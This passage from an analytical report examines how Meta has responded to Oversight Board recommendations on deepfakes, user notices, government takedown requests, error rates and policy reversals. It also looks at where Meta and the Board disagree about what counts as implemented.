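| Origin data and invisible watermarks on content from Meta's own AI tools | Implementing in part | In progress |
| Much more frequent "High Risk" labels | Assessing feasibility | In progress |
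| Published penalties for failing to disclose AI-generated content | Assessing feasibility | In progress |
| Crisis enforcement against misinformation that does not depend on outside partners | Work Meta already does | No further updates |
| A separate Community Standard for AI-generated content | No further action | No further updates |

Meta accepted none of the seven recommendations in full and rejected the separate standard. Based on the wording of its headline 80% figure, five of the seven would still count towards it. Meta says it already enforces its misinformation rule in crises without relying on outside partners, but this seems inconsistent with the case, in which user reports did not lead it to review the video.

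On 23 June, the Board overturned Meta's decision to leave up an Instagram video, reportedly made with AI, that impersonated a woman. The Oversight Board's *Non-Public Figures Need More Protection Over Sexualized Deepfakes* calls for stronger protection for people outside the public eye. Moon (2026) reported in *The Oversight Board says Meta needs to do more* that the Board wants Meta to treat such AI impersonation as non-consensual by default. The Board also wants a separate reporting category for it, and "connected accounts" that can report abuse on a victim's behalf.

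The Oversight Board's *New Decision Addresses Meta’s Rules on Non-Consensual Deepfake Intimate Images*, from an earlier case about AI-generated nude images of female public figures, had already suggested treating signs of AI generation as a signal that the person shown did not consent. In October 2025, Meta clarified that its rules on sexual exploitation cover AI-generated images and apps that "nudify" people. It then marked the recommendation complete, implemented in part, without saying that it had added the signal.

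In a case about videos on gender identity, the Board had also asked for connected accounts so that people could report bullying on behalf of its target. Meta was still assessing the idea at the end of 2025. It said letting people report for others is technically difficult and open to abuse.

The Board issued two more deepfake rulings on 17 September. One involved a video that made a Labour councillor in Scotland appear to say that refugees were welcome "even if they rape our women". The councillor and another user reported the video and then appealed, but no human reviewed it. When the Board raised the case, Meta decided that the video broke no rule and did not need an AI label.

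In the Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026), a majority found that the video was hate speech against refugees and ordered Meta to remove it. A majority also found that the video should have carried a "High Risk AI" label if it had not been hate speech. They called for wider use of such labels, measures to slow the spread of deceptive AI content and heavier penalties for accounts that repeatedly share it. One minority would have removed the video as misinformation, partly because Meta applies few AI labels in practice.

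That complaint could be right despite the hundreds of millions of labelled posts in October 2024 if Meta labels a lot of harmless content but misses many deceptive videos. The majority also asked for more data on when Meta applies its labels, which could help show whether this is happening.

The second September ruling concerned a video mocking a young Muslim campaigner. Constantin (2026), in *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*, counts nine recommendations across the two September cases. Meta had 60 days to respond to each ruling, which gave it until late August for the June ruling and mid-November for the September ones. Meta's table of 7 August predates both deadlines and includes no reply to any of the three rulings.

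### Telling users which rule they broke

Since its first decisions, the Oversight Board has asked Meta to tell users exactly why it removed their posts. Meta has named the specific policy in its notices since 2024, according to the Board's five-year report. The Board lists several of these recommendations as partially implemented in its undated table.

Telling users which policy they broke may not be enough. In an early case about a post on Armenians in Azerbaijan, Facebook told the user that the post was hate speech but not that the problem was a slur against a nationality. The Board feared the user might think Facebook had removed the post for raising a controversial subject, so it asked Facebook to tell users which specific rule within the policy they had broken.

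Meta has also declined to build a tool for correcting notices that cite the wrong policy, though it had earlier committed to this in part. The Board requested the tool after a case about weapons in Sudan. In the 2025 appendix, Meta says such mistakes are too rare to justify the resources, but it gives no figure for how often they happen.

Instagram users get even less information about warning screens, which cover a post without removing it. The Board asked Meta to notify users when it adds one and to explain why. Meta first agreed in full, then changed its commitment to "in part" and marked the work complete, though it acknowledged that it does not explicitly notify users.

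### Government requests

A government can ask Meta to remove a post for breaking national law or Meta's own rules. In a case about the solitary confinement of Abdullah Öcalan, a founder of the Kurdistan Workers' Party, the Board asked Meta to tell users about such requests and publish statistics on them.

Meta has made progress on notifying users about government requests. The Board's five-year report says Meta now informs all users whose posts it removes because of a government request and, unless the law forbids it, names the government body. For formal government reports that cite local law, Turner says the share of affected users whom Meta notified rose over one year by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram, and is close to 100% for content Meta restricts under local law. Turner does not give the starting rates, or any rate for requests that cite Meta's own rules.

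The Board asked Meta to publish the number and outcomes of government requests to remove posts for breaking Meta's own rules. These requests matter because Meta removes a post entirely if it breaks those rules, but may only restrict access to a post that breaks local law. Meta now publishes figures on requests from European Union member states and Türkiye, and has closed the recommendation as complete, implemented in part.

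Meta closed two similar recommendations with it. One came from a case in which London's Metropolitan Police had asked Meta to remove drill music, a style of rap. Requests from British police fall outside both sets of figures, so the public would not learn from this change how often such requests succeed.

Meta has also introduced a system of standard questions for government bodies to answer when they report content, and says the system covers 97% of eligible regulators. Meta is still assessing whether to audit its responses to governments for bias.

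### Account restrictions and error rates

Meta used EU figures to close the Trump recommendation on account restrictions, but those figures would not include restrictions on American accounts like Trump's. In its undated table, the Oversight Board lists this recommendation as "progress reported" and rates Meta's response "Not Comprehensive". Meta numbers the recommendation 18, but the Board numbers it 17. Number 18 in the Board's table is a different recommendation, about a policy for crises.

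The Board has had less success in getting Meta to publish how often it makes mistakes. In a case about posts on abortion in the United States, the Board found that Meta had wrongly removed posts with opposing views as threats of violence. The Board asked Meta to regularly publish the data it uses to judge how accurately it enforces its rules on violence and incitement. Meta has not provided the data, according to the Board's five-year report, so outsiders cannot tell whether the removals were isolated errors or part of a pattern.

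The Board has made similar requests in other cases. In 2021 it asked Meta for error rates by country and language under each Community Standard, and its undated table still lists that request as "progress reported". After a case about violence against gay men in West Africa, it asked how accurately Meta enforces its ban on exposing at-risk people. Meta agreed in part, but at the end of 2025 it had not secured enough data support for the work.

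The Board also recommended that Meta publish its internal audits of hate speech enforcement by human reviewers and automated systems, in a form that allows comparison between languages or regions. Meta has partly agreed. In the 2025 appendix, it reports that it has launched the first version of a new system for measuring accuracy and will share performance data as the system matures. It does not say whether it will publish those data or break them down by language.

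## Where do Meta and the Board disagree about what counts as implemented?

The Board compares Meta's work with the original recommendation, while Meta compares it with its own reply to that recommendation, so they sometimes give the same recommendation opposite labels. In other cases, Meta addresses something other than what the Board requested, or closes a recommendation without providing the evidence the Board asked for.

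The Board is sometimes more lenient than Meta. In its table of 24 January 2023, the Oversight Board listed at least seven recommendations as fully implemented, with proof, that Meta described as only partly implemented. Six of the seven concerned the wording or translation of Meta's rules. In one of them, the Board had asked for both the public rules and the internal guidance for moderators in Punjabi.

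In at least three other cases in that table, the Board recorded a refusal where Meta reported full or partial implementation, and the two disagree most about appeals.

### Human review of appeals

After the breast cancer case, the Board asked Meta to let users appeal to a human reviewer when an automated system removed their post for nudity. The January 2023 table lists Meta's answer as "Implemented fully". The Board rated that answer "Not Comprehensive" and gave the recommendation the status "declined after feasibility assessment". The recommendation kept this status in two later 2023 tables.

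The status is probably due to an exception in Meta's answer, though the Board's tables don't give a reason. Two digital rights advocates, York and Kayyali (2021), in *The Facebook Oversight Board is making good decisions*, quote the company as promising human review "except in cases where we have capacity constraints related to COVID-19", and argue that this exception had become the norm. (They date this to March 2019, before the pandemic, but probably meant March 2020.) The company also defended using automation to re-review decisions, which the Board wanted users to be able to avoid.

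York and Kayyali add that Facebook had endorsed the Santa Clara Principles in 2019. These civil society standards treat human review as a minimum for a meaningful appeal. York and Kayyali don't say what share of appeals received human review. The Board had asked Meta for that figure in connection with a similar recommendation, but still had no evidence when Shiffman and colleagues wrote in February 2024.

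Two later recommendations support the Board's view. After the Iran slogan case in January 2023, the Board asked Meta to revise its criteria for automatically closing some appeals without review, and to explain publicly how this worked. The requests show that filing an appeal did not guarantee that a person would look at it, though they covered appeals in general and so can't establish what happened to nudity appeals.

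The Board was probably right that Meta had not fully implemented the recommendation, though "declined" is an odd label for something Meta said it had done. The Board was also inconsistent. In a case from India, it asked Meta to restore human appeals to pre-pandemic levels. Meta replied that it was already doing this, and the Board recorded the claim as unproven instead of declined. Both recommendations concerned how many appeals humans reviewed, but only the one from the India case has a status that counts toward the Board's headline figure.

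Meta and the Board also define partial implementation differently. Meta counts work "related to the board's guidance", while the Board checks whether Meta has carried out a central part of the recommendation. Meta therefore counted its offer to audit the cross-check lists as partial implementation, but the Board listed that recommendation as omitted, declined or reframed.

### Answering a different question

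The Board asked Meta for a report on its enforcement during the COVID-19 pandemic, and Meta at first thought the request covered only misinformation. The Board wanted figures for all the Community Standards, including the number of removals, the share that relied entirely on automation and the number of cases in which users had no chance to appeal.

The conversation that cleared up the misunderstanding doesn't seem to have led to the report. The January 2023 table lists Meta's answer as "Work Meta already does", a label that ends Meta's updates. The Board rated the answer "Not Comprehensive" and listed the work as reported without proof, and it kept both assessments in its later 2023 tables. The Board could reasonably have called the recommendation reframed. The missing appeals figures would also have helped settle the dispute about human review by showing how often Meta used its pandemic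 exception.

The post in the Wampum Belt case was a picture that referred to the discovery of unmarked graves at a residential school for indigenous children in Canada. An automated system flagged it as hate speech and a human moderator agreed, although Meta's rules allow posts that condemn abuse or raise awareness of it. The Board asked Meta for accuracy figures on art and human rights posts, and asked whether a reviewer's location made a difference. Meta understood the request but considered it impractical.

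Meta objected that its rules had no separate category for artistic expression or human rights, so any test would have to cover all the hate speech exceptions together. It eventually reported on something even broader, the precision of its hate speech enforcement, which it called "consistently very high".

Overall precision can be high even when every removal of a rare type of post is wrong. Suppose one in every 1,000 posts Meta removed as hate speech was art or commentary of this kind. If all of those removals were wrong and all the others were right, precision would still be 99.9%.

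The Board nevertheless accepted the figure. In January 2023 it listed the recommendation as reported without proof, but both later tables gave the recommendation the highest status, full implementation demonstrated through published information. In 2024, Shiffman and colleagues, from the Board's data team, were much more critical, concluding that Meta had declined to give a small community the attention the Board wanted.

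Even "partially implemented" would have been a generous label for this recommendation, because Meta did not carry out its main request. Unless the Board has since changed its assessment, the recommendation is among the 60 it counted as fully implemented on 18 August 2025.

### Closing recommendations without the requested evidence

In the appendix to its report on the second half of 2025, Meta marked four recommendations "implementing in part" and "complete" without reporting that it had met the Board's measures of implementation. Two came from cases about the slogan "From the River to the Sea" and concern the Meta Content Library. The other two came from a 2023 policy advisory opinion on COVID-19 misinformation.

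| What the Board recommended | Evidence the Board asked for | What Meta reported |
|---|---|---|
| Give former CrowdTangle users access to the library within three weeks of applying | A complete list of those users and their waiting times, at least 75% of them three weeks or less | A new application portal, a fuller public log of changes and a guide with approximate review times |
| Make the library at least as useful as CrowdTangle | A survey of a representative sample of users in which at least 75% say they can reasonably do their research, with first results by the end of March 2025 | Continuing contact with users, and new features added partly because of their feedback |
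| Study how well penalties work against accounts that repeatedly spread misinformation | Results shared with the Board and a summary published | Updated policy pages, an explanation of strikes and unspecified internal changes |
| Report on government requests to review health misinformation | A separate section in Meta's regular enforcement report | Existing reports on enforcement and local-law restrictions, plus case studies |

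Privacy is a fair reason to withhold the list of former CrowdTangle users, but Meta could have published the share of applicants who got access within three weeks, which would not have identified anyone. The review times in its guide are rough estimates for applicants and don't show how long former CrowdTangle users waited. Meta moved the recommendation from "assessing feasibility" to finished in a single update.

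Meta gave no reason for not reporting a survey. It has improved the library, for example by adding comments and posts from groups and events. However, it did not report what share of users found the library adequate, and the people who give Meta feedback may not be typical. The Board's measure is also flawed because the survey would cover only people who already had access, so the library could meet the measure even if Meta had turned many researchers away.

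The Board wanted to know whether penalties worked, including whether cutting off an account's income from its posts reduced the incentive to spread falsehoods. Meta explained how its strikes operate and said it had changed its systems for repeat offenders. It also pointed to its request for the Board's advice on Community Notes, a programme in which users add context to potentially misleading posts. None of this shows whether a penalised account goes on to post less misinformation.

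Asked about government requests, Meta said it removes posts that break its rules no matter who reports them. When a post is reported under local law, Meta first checks it against its own rules and removes it if it breaks them. These removals would not appear in the figures Meta publishes on content restricted under local law. The Board had asked about them because a government could use a rule on health misinformation to get rid of criticism. Case studies may expose some abuses, but Meta chooses which studies to publish.

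The Board's latest full count, from 18 August 2025, does not reflect these closures because it predates Meta's report. In an itemised table from 2023, the Board listed the two misinformation recommendations as still awaiting Meta's first response. Under the Board's definitions, the Content Library improvements might count as partially implemented, since researchers can see the new features, while Meta's answer on government requests is closer to a reframing of the recommendation.

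### How much proof is reasonable?

Meta never agreed to meet the Board's standard of proof. Meta (2023) described the recommendations as "not binding" but promised a "substantial effort to consider and implement" each one. Given how Meta defines "complete", it can close a recommendation without the evidence the Board requires and still keep that promise.

Meta can also achieve the Board's aim in a different way. In the Navalny case, Meta said that highlighting a single insulting phrase, as the Board wanted, could mislead people. Instead, it warned users before they posted that the whole post might break a rule. Meta showed over 17 million of these warnings for bullying and harassment in the twelve weeks to 1 October 2023. This may be better for users than the Board's proposal because they can change a post before Meta removes anything, so the Board would have had little reason to insist on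 the exact wording of its recommendation.

The Board has sometimes asked for evidence that doesn't match what it recommended. It recommended that Facebook link its rule against blackface to the reasons for the rule. Meta said it was implementing this in full, but the Board listed the work as unproven and asked for the rate of blackface violations across markets and languages, before and after the change. Those data could show whether the explanation affected behaviour, but the Board only needed to read the rule to find out whether Facebook had added the explanation.

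Many early recommendations had no measure of implementation, so when Meta replied, it could not know what proof the Board would later request. Shiffman and colleagues acknowledge that the Board sets a high threshold for full implementation and that limited access to data makes that threshold hard to reach.

A lack of proof also doesn't mean that Meta has done nothing. Meta introduced improved detection of breast cancer posts in July 2021, but the Board didn't verify it until 2023. Meta may also have acted on some of the 47 recommendations that still lacked proof in August 2025.

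The main argument for the Board's approach is that Meta holds most of the evidence. In its five-year report, the Oversight Board says that it relies on Meta to explain what effect its recommendations have had and never gets as much access as it would like. If the Board accepted Meta's word whenever evidence was missing, Meta would have less reason to collect or share any.

Meta also decides when to stop reporting on a recommendation. Starting with its first periodic update, Facebook (2021) left out any recommendation on which it had already said it would give no further updates, though that first time this was only one of 18. Facebook (2021) also invited the Board and the public to review how it was implementing the recommendations, which is much harder to do for a recommendation once the company stops reporting on it.

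Cost and privacy are good reasons for Meta to offer different evidence, and the Board should accept that evidence when it answers the same question. Meta had a good case for a smaller or simpler test in the Wampum Belt assessment, which required labelling by hand. Its case is weaker for the four closures, because it did not cite cost in any of those updates and could have answered the main question in each with totals or summaries that named no users.

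### When Meta reverses a policy

The Oversight Board's tracking page lists seven statuses, but neither the Board nor Meta has one for a change that Meta makes and later undoes. Meta stops giving updates once it marks a recommendation "complete", so its reports have no regular place to mention a reversal.

This became more important in January 2025, when Meta ended its US fact-checking programme, as Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work* (2025) recounts. Meta also dropped restrictions on describing gay people as mentally ill and women as "household objects or property", according to The Star.

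A label that was accurate when Meta or the Board applied it can become outdated after such changes. In 2021, after a case about COVID-19 lockdowns in Brazil, the Board asked Meta to prioritise fact-checking of possible health misinformation from public authorities. Meta labelled this as work it already did, but the Board listed the claim as unproven. Meta has since closed its US fact-checking programme, so it can no longer send posts to fact-checkers through it, though its answer may still hold in Brazil.

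Other changes could make an old recommendation unnecessary. Meta did not specify which "less severe" violations it would stop scanning for, but if nudity is among them, its systems should wrongly remove fewer breast cancer posts.

The Board sometimes lowers a recommendation's status. Between two of its 2023 tables, it moved its request for an explanation of automatically closed appeals from "progress reported" to "declined after feasibility assessment". But the Board published only totals and net changes for August 2025, seven months after Meta's overhaul, and these don't show whether it lowered any recommendation's status because of a reversal.

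Meta has cited a change of policy as a reason to close a recommendation. It marked the research on misinformation penalties complete, citing updates to its approach to misinformation since 2023. The research might have been even more useful after those changes, because it could have shown whether Meta's penalties still deterred users.

The Board responded to the January 2025 overhaul with 17 new recommendations. In one, it asked Meta to compare the speed, accuracy and volume of Community Notes with those of outside fact-checking, update the Board every six months and publish the results. At the end of 2025, Meta was still assessing whether this was feasible.

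New recommendations add to the Board's total without correcting the status of older ones. If Meta adopted a change, dropped it and then restored it after a new recommendation, the Board could count two implementations for one change.
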